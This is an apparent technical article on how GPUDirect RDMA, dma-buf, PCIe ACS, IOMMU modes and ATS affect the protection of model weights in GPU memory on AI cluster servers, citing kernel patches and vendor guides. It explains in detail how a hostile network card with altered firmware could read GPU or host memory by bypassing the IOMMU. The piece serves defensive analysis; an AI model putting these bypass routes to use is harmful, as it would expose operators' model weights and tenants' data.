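Step 4 is the stronger protection because, unlike step 3, it doesn't depend on the network driver and the card working correctly. Once the mapping is removed, the old address no longer leads to the freed memory, even if the card still holds that address.

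In several generations of NVIDIA's driver, the callback could run at the same time as the network driver's own request to unpin, which could crash the kernel. The fix also changed how network drivers request persistent mappings, which NVIDIA says do not need a callback. Network drivers used to request one by leaving the callback empty, but now they have to use separate functions. Without a callback, NVIDIA's driver cannot request that the network driver give up access early.

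### nvidia-peermem and dma-buf

The network driver and NVIDIA's driver need a common interface before they can do this. The older one is `nvidia-peermem`, a kernel module that lets InfiniBand adapters use GPU memory by connecting NVIDIA's pinning functions to PeerDirect, an interface in NVIDIA's network driver package. The standard Linux kernel lacks PeerDirect, so NVIDIA requires either that package or a patched kernel. An administrator with root privileges also has to load the module by hand.

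The newer route uses dma-buf, the kernel's general system for sharing buffers between drivers. The program gets a file descriptor (a number that identifies an open file or similar object) from CUDA for a range of GPU memory. It passes this number to the network driver, which attaches to the buffer and pins it. The GPU driver (the exporter) then gives the network driver (the importer) addresses to load into the network card.

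NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* recommends dma-buf over `nvidia-peermem`, which it calls legacy. For users of Ubuntu kernels 6.8 and later, Canonical's *NVIDIA GPUDirect over Infiniband Migration Paths* lists the minimum versions for dma-buf as CUDA 11.7, the open-source variant of GPU driver 515, and NCCL 2.13.4. NCCL is the library that many machine-learning programs use to move data between GPUs.

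Dma-buf is part of the standard kernel, so developers outside NVIDIA can inspect and repair it. It also attaches each buffer to a named device, so the kernel can create an IOMMU mapping for that device alone. But its access rule is looser in one respect, because a program can pass a buffer's file descriptor to another process, and whoever holds the descriptor can use the buffer. Romanovsky (2026), in *[PATCH 0/4] dma-buf*, described the effect as "if you have the fd, you can keep using the memory indefinitely" and proposed a way for exporters to withdraw a buffer.

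An exporter could already notify importers that a buffer was no longer valid, but the kernel's RDMA code ignored the notice for pinned buffers. Romanovsky (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/4] dma-buf* revised the proposal, and in the discussion Gunthorpe, another kernel developer, explained that developers had believed exporters withdrew pinned buffers only after rare hardware errors. They had therefore tolerated the possible result, a fault called use-after-free, in which the network card goes on using memory that the exporter has taken back.

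VFIO, the part of Linux that gives devices to virtual machines, made this harder to accept. It needed to withdraw buffers when a device resets, and users can trigger resets, so an attacker might be able to cause the fault deliberately. Gunthorpe's answer was to have VFIO refuse importers that cannot give up a buffer. Applying the same rule to every exporter would have been safer, but he wrote that it "would break a number of widely used NIC/GPU flows".

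In a later version of the patches, Romanovsky had existing exporters wait for the importer to finish after a hardware error, however long that takes. This avoids the use-after-free but may leave the exporter stuck until a program notices the error and releases the buffer.

Some network drivers have since added proper support for withdrawing buffers. *RDMA/irdma* (Moroni, 2026) added it to Intel's RDMA driver in March. When an exporter withdraws a buffer, the driver tells the card to invalidate the buffer's key, a number that requests must carry to use the buffer, so any later request with that key fails. The driver also keeps the key reserved until the program releases its registration, because the card might otherwise assign the same key to a new buffer and let old requests reach it. If the card fails to invalidate the key, the driver requests a reset of the card.

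This gap is limited because the exporter normally keeps the memory allocated while an importer holds a dma-buf. Freeing a buffer in the ordinary way therefore does not hand its pages to another program, but the old contents remain and the network card can still read them. A registration that someone forgot to close probably exposes model weights more often than a use-after-free does.

### A second PCIe function beside the GPU

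NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, an NVIDIA CPU. NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration* explains that direct traffic between a GPU and a network card typically requires ATS, which Grace does not support over PCIe. NVIDIA's solution is to use Data Direct, a second PCIe function on the ConnectX-8 network card. In the GB300 node described earlier, Data Direct is in the same PCIe domain as the GPU.

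Data Direct is only a DMA engine. Hadas (2024), in *[PATCH mlx5-next 1/8] net/mlx5*, the Linux code that supports it, describes a function with no network capabilities and no command interface, which programs do not use directly. The main function handles the network traffic, while Data Direct reads and writes the GPU's memory on its behalf. A program requests this path with a flag when it registers a dma-buf, and the driver then does the following:

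1. It pins the buffer and maps it for the Data Direct function, so that the IOMMU will accept that function's requests.
2. It creates an internal key that lists the buffer's addresses.
3. It creates a second key that points to the internal one, and gives the program this second key.

The IOMMU treats a network card with a Data Direct function as two devices with separate permissions. If an administrator detaches that function from its driver, the driver immediately revokes the internal keys, even though programs still hold their own keys.

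When it starts, the driver creates a much broader key that underlies the internal keys. Hadas's code gives this key local and remote read and write rights over the full 64-bit address range, using addresses that the card does not translate. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Patch Support for ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9* confirms that Data Direct keys must use this untranslated mode. The broad key stays in the driver's protection domain, so a program should not be able to use it, and the internal keys limit each program to its own buffer.

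A flaw in how the card handles keys could remove that limit. The program could then reach any address the IOMMU allows the Data Direct function to reach, which in pass-through mode is every address the function can form. A translating IOMMU would restrict the program to the buffers mapped for Data Direct, at least for requests that go through the IOMMU.

NVIDIA enables Data Direct by default on the card's physical functions, which the host normally uses itself. An administrator has to enable it separately on each virtual function, which the host can assign to a virtual machine.

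The set-up code is also new, and it has had at least one mistake. Hadas's patches added a kernel function that pins a dma-buf for a chosen device. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43128 kernel* (2026) records that this function could unpin a buffer twice if mapping it failed. The extra unpin could cancel another device's pin and let the exporter move memory that device was still using. Red Hat issued a series of updates between May and July 2026.

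### Checks at set-up and checks on every access

| Check | Component | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| May this program expose this GPU memory? | NVIDIA's driver, using ownership or tokens; with dma-buf, possession of the file descriptor | Once, at set-up |
| Which addresses and rights does the card receive? | The network driver | Once, at set-up |
| Does the request have a valid key, and does it stay within the buffer? | The network card | Every access |
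| Where should the request go? | The PCIe switches, using the address and the ACS settings | Every access |
| Is the page mapped for this device? | The IOMMU, if it is translating addresses | Every access that reaches the root complex |
| Is there GPU memory behind this BAR address? | The GPU | Every access |

Only the network card's check on each access distinguishes one program or remote machine from another. An attacker who replaces the card's firmware controls that check. If the IOMMU is off or in pass-through mode, the card can then read any weights mapped in the GPU's BAR, including those that a registration cache left mapped after an earlier transfer.

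## Why do AI clusters loosen the checks between devices?

By default, Linux sets PCIe switches to send traffic between two devices up to the root complex, where the IOMMU can check it. Operators of AI clusters often turn this setting off because the detour slows transfers between GPUs and network cards. In one set of tests, the detour cut transfer speed from 390 gigabits a second to 85. NVIDIA and AMD advise turning the setting off on most bare-metal servers, which run programs directly on the hardware instead of in virtual machines.

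### How a request misses the IOMMU

Suppose a network card and a GPU sit below the same switch, and the GPU's BAR starts at 256 gigabytes and spans 128 gigabytes. The card sends a read request for the address at 300 gigabytes. That address is in the range behind the GPU's port, so the switch sends the request straight to the GPU. The GPU's completion returns the same way. Neither packet reaches the root complex, so the IOMMU cannot reject or log the request.

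Requests for host memory still go up to the root complex, so a translating IOMMU can block a network card from host memory while the card freely reads a neighbouring GPU's memory. Gunthorpe (2025) describes this bypass in a proposed Linux kernel change, *iommu: Compute iommu_groups properly for PCIe switches*, and identifies ACS as the way to force requests between devices up to the IOMMU.

ACS has seven controls, which software can turn on or off separately at each port of a switch. Root ports and devices with several functions can have them too.

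| Control | What a port does when the control is on |
|---|---|
| Source validation | Rejects a request if the bus number in its requester ID does not belong below the port |
| Translation blocking | Rejects memory requests that carry ATS markings, including those marked as already translated |
| Request redirect | Sends peer-to-peer requests up towards the root complex instead of across the switch |
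| Completion redirect | Sends the returning data up the same way, unless the packet permits looser ordering |
| Upstream forwarding | Sends a packet further up if it came from below and its address leads back down through the same port |
| Egress control | Blocks or redirects peer-to-peer requests to ports on a list |
| Direct translated | Lets requests marked as already translated cross the switch, even when request redirect is on |

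Request redirect routes requests between devices through the IOMMU. Completion redirect keeps packets in order, because data returning by the direct route could overtake an earlier write that was redirected through the root complex. Upstream forwarding matters when one switch sits below another. After the lower switch redirects a packet upward, the packet's address may lead back through the port where it entered the upper switch. Without upstream forwarding, the upper switch could send the packet back down before it reaches the root complex.

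Source validation changes no routes and only guards against forged requester IDs.

A port's redirect settings apply to packets from the device below it. They do not shield that device from other devices (Gunthorpe, 2025, *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS*). To keep a network card out of a GPU's memory, an operator has to turn on request redirect at the card's port, because turning it on at the GPU's port restricts only the GPU.

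### Speed with and without the detour

Yan presented *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup* at the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers. The talk included measurements of how fast servers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and ConnectX-7 network cards sent data from GPU memory over RDMA. Yan varied the ACS setting and the GPU's position relative to the card, on bare metal and in a virtual machine. Speeds are approximate, in gigabits a second.

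| Position of GPU and card | ACS | Bare metal | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same switch | On | 85 | 85 |
| Same switch | Off | 390 | 85 |
| Different switches, same processor | Off | 255 | 255 |
| Different processors | Off | 250 | 250 |

Each H100 in NVIDIA's DGX servers has 80 gigabytes (640 gigabits) of memory. Reading all of it through the network card would take about 7.5 seconds at 85 gigabits a second and about 1.6 seconds at 390.

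This difference matters a lot in a training run, because the GPUs exchange data constantly and may have to wait for it. A network that is 4.6 times slower can leave expensive hardware idle. The slowdown would hardly hinder someone stealing weights, who would still need only 7.5 seconds. The detour protects the weights only if the IOMMU then rejects the request.

The slowdown was worst when packets went up from a switch to the root complex and came back down to the same switch. A GPU and a card on different switches also communicate through the root complex, but they reached about 250 gigabits a second, so the trip through it does not fully explain the slowdown. Yan's slides don't explain the difference. According to NVIDIA's GPUDirect manual, bugs, mostly in chipsets, make direct transfers slow or unreliable on some systems, which may be part of the reason.

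A second set of results in the slides shows only 120 gigabits a second, rather than 390, on bare metal with ACS off and both devices under one switch. At that rate, transferring 80 gigabytes would take 5.3 seconds. The other figures match the first set. Yan compared servers from Dell and Supermicro, so the two sets may come from different makers' machines, but the slides do not label them.

In the virtual machine, turning ACS off did not raise the speed. Turning on ATS, which lets the card obtain address translations in advance, raised it from 85 to 390. On bare metal, the speed was 390 with or without ATS. Yan concluded that ACS, the IOMMU and the direct translated control should all be on for a virtual machine, with ATS enabled at both the root complex and the device.

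### GPUDirect with a translating IOMMU

Yan's result seems to contradict NVIDIA's manual, whose 21 May 2026 edition still requires the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode. According to the manual, GPUDirect RDMA needs physical addresses to be the same for every device, so it cannot work with any translation other than one-to-one. Yet Yan's virtual machine used GPUDirect at full speed, and virtual machines depend on translation to confine their devices to their own memory. AMD even recommends translation for peer-to-peer DMA on its Radeon graphics cards.

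The manual's rule fits a driver that loads an address from the GPU's BAR into the network card unchanged. If the IOMMU is translating and the card's request reaches it, the IOMMU treats that address as an IOVA. It will probably find no entry for the address and reject the request.

A driver can avoid this by obtaining an address that is valid for its own device. The same manual documents functions that NVIDIA added for this in CUDA 8.0. They map the GPU's BAR pages into another device's I/O address space, mainly for platforms where devices and the processor use different addresses for the same PCIe window. Dma-buf's per-device mappings serve the same purpose. GPUDirect can therefore work with translation when the drivers and platform support it, but the manual contains no general guarantee of this.

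A transfer with a valid address can still be slow. The switch normally does not recognise an IOVA as belonging to the GPU, so it sends the packet up to the IOMMU whether request redirect is on or off. The IOMMU translates the address, and the root complex sends the packet back down. This detour probably explains why Yan's virtual machine stayed at 85 gigabits a second with ACS off. With ATS, the card already has the translated address, and the direct translated control lets the switch send the packet straight to the GPU.

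| Settings | Address the card sends | Route to the GPU | When the IOMMU checks the page | Yan's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU off or pass-through, redirect off | BAR address | Across the switch | Never | 390 |
| IOMMU off or pass-through, redirect on | BAR address | Up and back down | Never | 85 |
| IOMMU translating, no ATS | IOVA | Up and back down | On every request | 85 |
| IOMMU translating, ATS and direct translated on | BAR address marked as translated | Across the switch | When the card asks for the translation | 390 |

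Yan does not give the IOMMU mode for each test, so the pairing of speeds with settings is partly inferred from how the addresses work.

If an operator turns on request redirect but leaves the IOMMU in pass-through mode, traffic slows to 85 gigabits a second and the IOMMU still doesn't limit which pages the packets can access. Protecting GPU memory requires both request redirect and IOMMU translation.

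Another reason virtual machines need ACS is that the software inside them uses addresses that are valid only there, and one of these may match an address in another device's BAR. If request redirect is off, the switch could send a packet meant for the virtual machine's memory to that device instead.

### What translation costs ordinary traffic

Pass-through mode also speeds up traffic that doesn't go through a GPU, such as data that a network card writes to host memory. ESnet's *Boot Settings (Grub)* (2025), a tuning page from the US Department of Energy's research network, reports that throughput over several parallel connections rose from 80 to 180 gigabits a second on servers without virtual machines. ESnet recommends pass-through mode for any server with a network card of 100 gigabits a second or more.

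The setting on ESnet's page, `iommu=pt`, turns off address translation for the host's devices, although the page describes the change as enabling the IOMMU. The servers were presumably translating addresses before. ESnet does not name the processor, the kernel version or the earlier mode, so its figure is better evidence that translation can add a lot of overhead than of how much it usually adds.

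Rajapaksha and colleagues measured a throughput loss of about 30 per cent in strict mode and almost none with delayed invalidation, which suggests that invalidation can cause most of the slowdown. ESnet's servers lost 56 per cent relative to pass-through. If they were in strict mode, delayed invalidation might have recovered much of the speed and kept most of the protection.

This problem should affect RDMA less, because its buffers are long-lived and the kernel has little to invalidate. The card may still have to wait for address translations when it uses more pages than the IOTLB can cover, but neither set of measurements isolates that delay for RDMA.

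### The vendors' written advice

The NCCL library relies heavily on direct transfers between devices. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, a chapter of the 2026 NCCL guide, warns that sending this traffic through the root complex can slow it greatly or even cause a hang. So it advises operators of bare-metal servers to disable ACS on PCIe switches. For virtual machines, it advises keeping ACS on and enabling ATS in the network cards.

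The bare-metal instructions remove more protection than the speed problem requires. NVIDIA's command writes zero to a port's whole ACS control register, which turns off source validation along with the redirects. A device below that port could then put another device's requester ID on its packets. According to the guide, an operator can also disable ACS on some systems by switching off VT-d in the firmware settings. That disables Intel's IOMMU entirely, including its checks on interrupts.

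Linux has a narrower option, `disable_acs_redir`, which leaves source validation unchanged. According to Yan, it clears request redirect, completion redirect and egress control, which is enough to let peer-to-peer traffic pass.

NVIDIA ships its own servers with relaxed settings. *DGX Software Stack* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists the configuration for DGX OS 7, NVIDIA's version of Ubuntu Linux for DGX machines, up to release 7.3.1. The listing sets IOMMU pass-through mode for every DGX server from the A100 to the B300, but not for the Grace-based GB200 and GB300. It disables ACS redirect on all of these servers, including the Grace-based ones.

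NVIDIA also offers DGX software for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. In a guide dated 15 July, NVIDIA (2026) describes performance profiles for the A100 to the B300, which should activate automatically after installation. The profiles printed for the A100 and H100 both include `iommu=pt`. The H100 profile appears twice in the guide, once with a component called `nvidia-acs-disable` and once without it, so operators cannot tell from the guide whether the standard profile turns off ACS redirect. According to NVIDIA, the component "removes isolation between devices" and may put more of them in one IOMMU group.

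In the same guide, NVIDIA is much more cautious about processor security. An optional profile turns off the defences against Spectre, Meltdown and similar flaws, which let one program infer another's data. NVIDIA puts a danger notice on this profile, restricts it to trusted and isolated systems, and suggests keeping the defences if removing them improves performance by less than 5 per cent. It attaches no such warning or test to pass-through mode, which is part of the standard profile. The reason may be the difference in how much speed is lost. NVIDIA estimates that the processor defences slow GPU computing by 3 to 8 per cent; ACS cut the transfer speed of Yan's bare-metal server by 78 per cent.

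AMD gives similar advice for its Instinct accelerators, on undated pages. *Kernel Parameters* lists `iommu=pt` among the required boot options because it lets a device bypass translation, which improves performance. *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* describes ACS as a security feature that uses the root complex as a checkpoint, then recommends disabling it on every device in a bare-metal server. ACS can stay on for virtual machines if ATS is also on. AMD warns that a firmware option to disable ACS often covers only some of the devices, and it supplies a script to disable ACS on the rest.

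According to AMD's page, an operator who keeps the stricter settings may see a warning from RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, that `iommu=pt` is missing. The page also lists enabled ACS as a possible cause when a job hangs. Someone trying to get a new cluster running could easily add `iommu=pt` and disable ACS without considering what the checks were for.

AMD does not recommend disabling the IOMMU altogether, except on older Linux distributions whose kernels cannot otherwise support peer-to-peer DMA.

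### Groups that look safer than they are

Gunthorpe found that Linux formed the wrong IOMMU groups for a common arrangement, a switch with one device below each of two ports. With ACS off at both ports, the devices could reach each other directly, but the kernel still put them in separate groups. It grouped each device with the port above it without checking whether the two ports could exchange packets.

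This error is dangerous when a server runs virtual machines for different customers. An administrator might see two groups and give a GPU to one customer and a network card to another. The second customer could then program the card to read the first customer's GPU memory. Gunthorpe called this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model". The proposed fix would merge such groups, which could stop some existing setups from working until their operators turn ACS back on.

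In the September 2025 version of the patch, Gunthorpe suggested that nobody had noticed because people rarely use the boot options that disable ACS. NVIDIA's DGX software widely uses one of these options. But NVIDIA's guides list virtualization as unsupported on these systems, so their owners would have had less reason to rely on the groups.

The groups can also go out of date, because Linux forms them once, when it first discovers the devices. Launchpad's *Add a kernel command-line option 'config_acs'*, a request to add an ACS option to Ubuntu's NVIDIA kernel, notes that changing the controls after boot can make the groups inaccurate. The commands from NVIDIA's NCCL guide and AMD's script make this kind of change on a running server. Afterwards, the group list may still show the isolation the server had at boot.

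The new option, `config_acs`, lets an operator set every ACS control for particular devices at boot, before the kernel forms the groups. The strict defaults often slowed direct transfers or stopped them from working, and the developers wanted a more precise fix than disabling all isolation. An operator can, for example, block all direct traffic, allow only translated requests, or let one device reach another but not the reverse.

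### One-way traffic on GB300

NVIDIA uses that one-way arrangement on its GB200 and GB300 systems with ConnectX-8 cards. These cards reach the GPU through Data Direct, their second PCIe function. NVIDIA (2025) published a guide to this method in July and changed the recommended ACS settings on 28 August. NVIDIA's testing instructions give different controls for each kind of port:

| Port | Request redirect | Completion redirect | Source validation | Upstream forwarding |
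|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch port above the GPU | On | Off | On | On |
| Switch port above Data Direct | Off | On | On | On |
| Grace root port above the GPU | On | On | Off | On |

When Data Direct reads GPU memory, its request enters the switch through a port with request redirect off, so the request goes directly to the GPU. The GPU's reply enters through a port with completion redirect off and returns directly. But a request from the GPU to Data Direct has to go up to the root complex, and so does the reply.

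The settings therefore restrict the GPU's access to the card but not the card's access to the GPU, which could expose weights in GPU memory. If an attacker controls Data Direct, the IOMMU cannot stop requests that cross the switch to the GPU's BAR.

This arrangement is still stricter than disabling ACS everywhere. Source validation stays on at the switch ports next to the devices, which makes it harder for one device to impersonate another. A request from Data Direct to host memory, or to a GPU elsewhere in the machine, still has to go up to the root complex, where a translating IOMMU can check it. The card's main function is in a different PCIe domain from the GPU, so it has no direct route across that switch.

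NVIDIA's DGX configuration leaves pass-through mode off on these systems, so the kernel uses its default, which is normally translation. Pass-through may cause problems on Grace processors. Red Hat removed it from the default settings for Arm machines in OpenShift, its platform for running software in containers, after it made NVIDIA's GPU validator fail.

The one-way settings are hard to work out by hand because they depend on which devices are below which port. *kernel-boot: Add rdma_topo tool* introduced a program that reads a server's PCIe layout and generates the matching `config_acs` boot option. According to its description, NVIDIA's latest systems have several PCIe paths and need "special asymmetric ACS".

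Older software can undo this work. NVIDIA tells operators to remove `nvidia-acs-disable`, which it calls a legacy package, because it would force ACS off. If the package cleared request redirect at the GPU's port, the GPU could also reach Data Direct without going through the IOMMU. The December 2025 edition of the DGX OS 7 documentation came out after NVIDIA changed the ACS settings, but it still includes the package and marks the GB300 for disabling ACS redirect. Because the two documents conflict, operators can't tell which controls are on from a server's name and software version.

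### Exposure and evidence of attacks

On a bare-metal server in pass-through mode with ACS redirect off, a device can read host memory and the BARs of other devices below its switch. This follows from the routing rules, and Gunthorpe treats it as a security problem in the patches, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used such access to steal a model. Yan's tests moved data that the drivers had shared by design, and neither the vendors' guides nor Gunthorpe's patches describe a cluster attack that depended on these settings.

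The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attackers have not tried. Requests that stay within a switch never reach the IOMMU, and in pass-through mode the IOMMU has no page permissions to enforce on the requests that do reach it. In either case, it would not record a fault if a card read weights that its driver had not requested.

An attacker would first need to control a device in the right place, and the GPU's BAR would have to expose the weights. A network card is the most useful device to control because it can also send the weights out of the server.

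## What does a device skip when it translates addresses itself?

Address Translation Services (ATS) let a device get a physical address from the IOMMU once, store it, and use it for many later requests. The device marks those requests as already translated, and the IOMMU normally lets them through without checking the address. A hostile device can put the same mark on a request for an address it chose itself, and so read memory that the kernel never mapped for it, even when the IOMMU is in strict mode.

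### From translation request to invalidation

A two-bit field in the header of each memory request shows whether the request is an ordinary one, a request for a translation, or one that carries a translated address. Take the earlier example of a network card that needs to read IOVA ff528000, which the kernel has mapped to physical address e670000. With ATS, the sequence is as follows:

1. The card sends a translation request containing ff528000.
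2. The IOMMU looks up the address in the card's page tables, as it would for an ordinary request. It returns e670000 and the page's read and write permissions instead of the data.
3. The card stores the address and permissions in its own cache, which Intel calls a device TLB.
4. The card sends a read request for e670000, marked as translated. The IOMMU passes it to memory without using the page tables.
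5. When the driver unmaps the buffer, the kernel deletes the page-table entry and has the IOMMU send the card an invalidation message. The card finishes any requests that use the old address, removes it from the cache and sends a confirmation.

The device's cache reduces demand on the IOMMU's own cache, the IOTLB, which many devices share. Markettos and colleagues cite an IOTLB with 64 entries, which cover only 256 kilobytes of memory in 4-kilobyte pages. They also recorded the addresses that different devices used and found that a graphics card's requests were spread over far more memory than a network card's. A device maker can size the cache to suit the device's workload.

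Steps 3 to 5 depend on the device behaving correctly. A hostile card could ignore the permissions, or confirm an invalidation and keep using the old address. It could also skip the translation request and invent a physical address.

### The check on a translated request

When a translated request arrives, the IOMMU checks only that the device may send such requests and does not validate the physical address, according to *iommu/vt-d* (Lu, 2023), a proposed change to Linux's driver for Intel IOMMUs. In the example, the card could send a translated read for e671000, the next physical page, and the IOMMU would let it through even though the kernel never mapped that page for the card.

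The IOMMU cannot easily use the page tables for a stricter check because they are indexed by IOVA. To check whether physical address e671000 is mapped for the card, it would have to search the card's tables for an entry that points there, or use a separate table indexed by physical address. Either would add work to every request, which ATS is meant to avoid.

| Request from the card | Address it carries | What the IOMMU checks |
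|---|---|---|
| Ordinary read | IOVA | The page's mapping and permissions |
| Translation request | IOVA | The page's mapping and permissions, and whether the card may use ATS |
| Translated read that reaches the root complex | Physical address | Whether the card may send translated requests |
| Translated read that crosses a switch to another device | Address in that device's BAR | Nothing |

An unaltered card marks a request as translated only after getting the address from the IOMMU. Software that commands the card, including a tenant's software in a virtual machine, still works with IOVAs and cannot choose a physical address. With ATS, the IOMMU therefore still protects against hostile software using an unaltered card, but loses much of its protection against a card whose hardware or firmware an attacker controls.

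ATS adds little to what a device can reach in pass-through mode, because the device's ordinary requests can already reach all of host memory. ATS matters on servers where the operator has kept translation on.

### Thunderclap's bypass

Markettos and colleagues tested this on a Linux machine with the IOMMU on, using a programmable board that imitated an Intel network card. At first the board did not list ATS among its features and could not reach any memory.

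The researchers then configured the board to report ATS support to the host. Linux accepted the report and enabled ATS. The board marked every request as translated and gained unrestricted access to memory.

Linux allowed any device that listed ATS to use it, so the board did not need a flaw in the IOMMU. Translation blocking, the ACS control that rejects requests that use ATS at a port, could have stopped the attack, but it was off by default. Markettos and colleagues suggested that performance might be the reason.

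The attack required ATS, and only two of the nine test machines, a server and a Dell laptop, supported it. FreeBSD and macOS did not support ATS, and the researchers suspected that Windows did not either.

The board in the experiment could also form any PCIe packet, which an ordinary network card with altered firmware may not be able to do. On some cards, circuits that firmware cannot change may set the mark that labels an address as translated. The experiment shows what the host will accept from a hostile device, but not which commercial cards an attacker could turn into one.

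### Linux's fixes in 2018 and 2019

Linux 4.18 gained a boot option, `pci=noats`, that disables ATS for the whole machine. Kupfer wrote the patch (*PCI*, 2018) because a malicious device could use ATS to reach any physical address. With the option set, the kernel's ATS functions fail immediately and the IOMMU does not use device caches. The patch covered Intel's and AMD's IOMMUs but left ATS on by default, so it helped only administrators who knew about the problem.

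Before November 2018, Linux had been enabling ATS automatically for any device that supported it whenever the IOMMU was on. That month, the patch *iommu/vt-d* (Westerberg, 2018) made Intel's IOMMU driver stop doing this for devices that the kernel had marked as untrusted. Westerberg called this a "big hammer" and left open the possibility of letting users allow ATS selectively if the change caused performance problems.

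ATS has to be enabled in both the device and the IOMMU. Westerberg's patch stopped the kernel from enabling it in the device, but a hostile device can ignore that setting and send translated requests anyway. Lu (2019), in *iommu/vt-d*, found that the IOMMU driver still allowed these requests from any device that advertised ATS. Lu's fix made the driver treat untrusted devices as having no ATS support, so the IOMMU rejected their translated requests. By March 2019, Linux's maintainers were copying the fix into an older kernel, version 5.0.

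### Which devices Linux trusts

These default protections depend on whether Linux marks a device as untrusted, which it determines from the port the device is connected to. Linux marks every device below a root port as untrusted if the machine's firmware has given that port a property called `ExternalFacingPort`. In the 2023 discussion of the Intel driver, Lu reported seeing this property only on Thunderbolt ports, at least on machines that use ACPI, the usual way for servers and PCs to describe their hardware to the kernel.

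The rule doesn't depend on who made the device or what firmware it runs. The 2018 and 2019 fixes therefore protect a laptop from a malicious docking station, but they normally don't apply to the network cards in a GPU cluster, because those cards sit in internal slots and count as trusted.

Linux could mark internal slots as untrusted too, but Gunthorpe opposed this in the same discussion because it would force devices in those slots out of pass-through mode, which Linux does not allow for untrusted devices. For an AI cluster, this would remove the setting that vendors recommend for speed.

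A trusted device does not always get ATS. Tian, an Intel developer, listed three conditions for Intel machines:

- The IOMMU supports device caches.
- The firmware lists the root port above the device as supporting ATS.
- Linux has not marked the device as untrusted.

The firmware's list describes what the port can do, so it gives no assurance about the card plugged into it. Another Intel firmware table, SATC, lists devices that are built into the processor package and have been fully validated not to misuse translated requests. Linux could use this table to apply a stricter rule, but Tian said the Intel driver still based its decision on the untrusted mark.

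Lu's 2023 patch proposed an option, `relax_ats`, that would have let trusted devices use ATS even if the firmware did not list their ports. Lu intended it for companies that buy ordinary servers, add their own cards and cannot change the firmware. Murphy, another kernel developer, objected that ATS might not work safely on hardware that Intel had not validated for it. Administrators who knew that their firmware was wrong could already override its tables. Lu agreed and dropped the patch.

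### Why virtual machines use ATS

Operators accept these risks because virtual machines need the IOMMU to keep translating addresses, and ATS restores fast transfers between devices while it does, as Yan's tests showed. NVIDIA's *Appendix*, part of a guide to running GPUs in virtual machines, also requires ATS for the best GPUDirect RDMA performance.

ATS is off by default on NVIDIA's network cards. To turn it on, an administrator has to change a setting on each card and restart the host, because restarting only the virtual machine does not fully reset the card. This default offers little protection against altered firmware, because a malicious card could still advertise ATS support, as Thunderclap's board did.

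The administrator also has to set the ACS controls on root ports and on the downstream ports of switches. NVIDIA tells administrators to turn on source validation, request redirect, completion redirect, upstream forwarding and direct translated, and to turn off translation blocking and egress control. Untranslated requests between devices then go up to the IOMMU, while translated ones cross the switch directly. The host loses these settings at every restart, so NVIDIA supplies a script to run each time on the host, outside the virtual machines.

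These settings confine a tenant's software well, because a card that follows the protocol requests a translation first and the IOMMU rejects any address that is not in the tenant's tables.

A hostile card can mark a request as translated and address it to the BAR of a GPU below the same switch. The switch delivers the request directly, so the IOMMU cannot apply even its usual check that the card may use ATS. The card could therefore read weights exposed in the GPU's BAR even if Linux had not enabled ATS for it. Translation blocking at the card's port would stop this, but NVIDIA's settings turn that blocking off because it would also stop the card's legitimate translated requests.

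Host memory has slightly more protection because a translated request for it reaches the IOMMU, which rejects the request if Linux has not enabled ATS for the card. If ATS is enabled, the card can read the memory of the host and of every ordinary virtual machine on the server.

### Devices that cannot work without ATS

Most devices use ATS only to speed up transfers, so an administrator can turn it off and accept slower ones. Some newer devices can't work properly without it. Compute Express Link (CXL) is a set of protocols that run over the same physical links as PCIe. One of them, CXL.cache, lets a device cache host memory while the hardware keeps the cached copies consistent with the processor's caches.

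Gunthorpe (2026) explained in *PCI* that CXL.cache is defined only for translated physical addresses, because the hardware needs them to remove outdated copies from caches. A device can get these addresses only through ATS.

This caused a problem on Arm machines in pass-through mode. Linux's Arm driver normally left ATS off in that mode, since a device gains little from looking up addresses that translation does not change. The driver turned ATS on only when the device also worked in a program's address space. Without ATS, a CXL.cache device could not reach host memory over that protocol.

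In January 2026, Chen proposed keeping ATS on for these devices, in *PCI*. A companion patch added NVIDIA devices that send similar requests but do not identify themselves as CXL devices. By the sixth version, the list included one range of NVIDIA GPUs, labelled GB20B, and the ConnectX-10 family's connection for NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's link between chips (Chen, 2026, *PCI*). It did not include other NVIDIA GPUs, such as the H100.

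#### Who should decide

Several developers argued that the kernel should not make this choice alone. Tian recalled that Williams, then at Intel, wanted administrators to have a setting, since some might value security more than a working CXL.cache device. Williams confirmed this and argued that the untrusted mark was no longer adequate, because newer devices could prove their identity and CXL.cache gave attackers new ways to get data out of processor caches. Williams proposed leaving ATS off until software outside the kernel allowed it under the administrator's policy.

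Lucero went further and opposed enabling ATS by default for any device. Lucero argued that even a device its vendor confirms as genuine might not be safe, because a government agency could pressure the vendor. A certificate that only proves who made the card does little to address that concern.

Gunthorpe replied that CXL did not give a device any more access than PCIe did, because a device can already read the whole system's memory if the IOMMU accepts its translated requests. Williams largely accepted this for current machines. But he said that even if a future IOMMU limited a device to physical addresses it had properly obtained, the device might still learn about other data by using CXL.cache to interfere with memory that shares the same parts of the processor's cache. He did not present an experiment to show that this attack works.

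Gunthorpe's argument is stronger for the case the patches changed. On an Arm machine in pass-through mode, a CXL.cache device can already read host memory with ordinary PCIe requests, so keeping ATS on gives it little extra access. Williams's concern matters more on machines where the operator wants the IOMMU to confine the device.

The two developers agreed on a safer procedure for administrators who want one:

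1. Before the operating system starts, the IOMMU blocks all DMA, including translated requests.
2. Linux starts its IOMMU driver but keeps the block in place.
3. The kernel leaves it to software outside the kernel to load the device's driver.
4. That software checks the device and accepts it by loading the driver.
5. The kernel then lifts the block and enables ATS.

This would base permission to use ATS on the device itself rather than on where it is plugged in. The decision would still depend on the quality of the check in step 4, and an attacker who alters a device's firmware after that check could regain use of ATS.

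In January 2026, Linux's IOMMU drivers instead all set up translation and enabled ATS before the device's own driver loaded. Intel's driver enabled ATS as soon as it discovered a device, so that programs with their own address spaces would not lose ATS when the device's main domain changed. Tian acknowledged that the developers had considered only functionality, not security. In May, Gunthorpe repeated that the kernel must at least keep ATS off while it is blocking a device.

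#### What the kernel accepted

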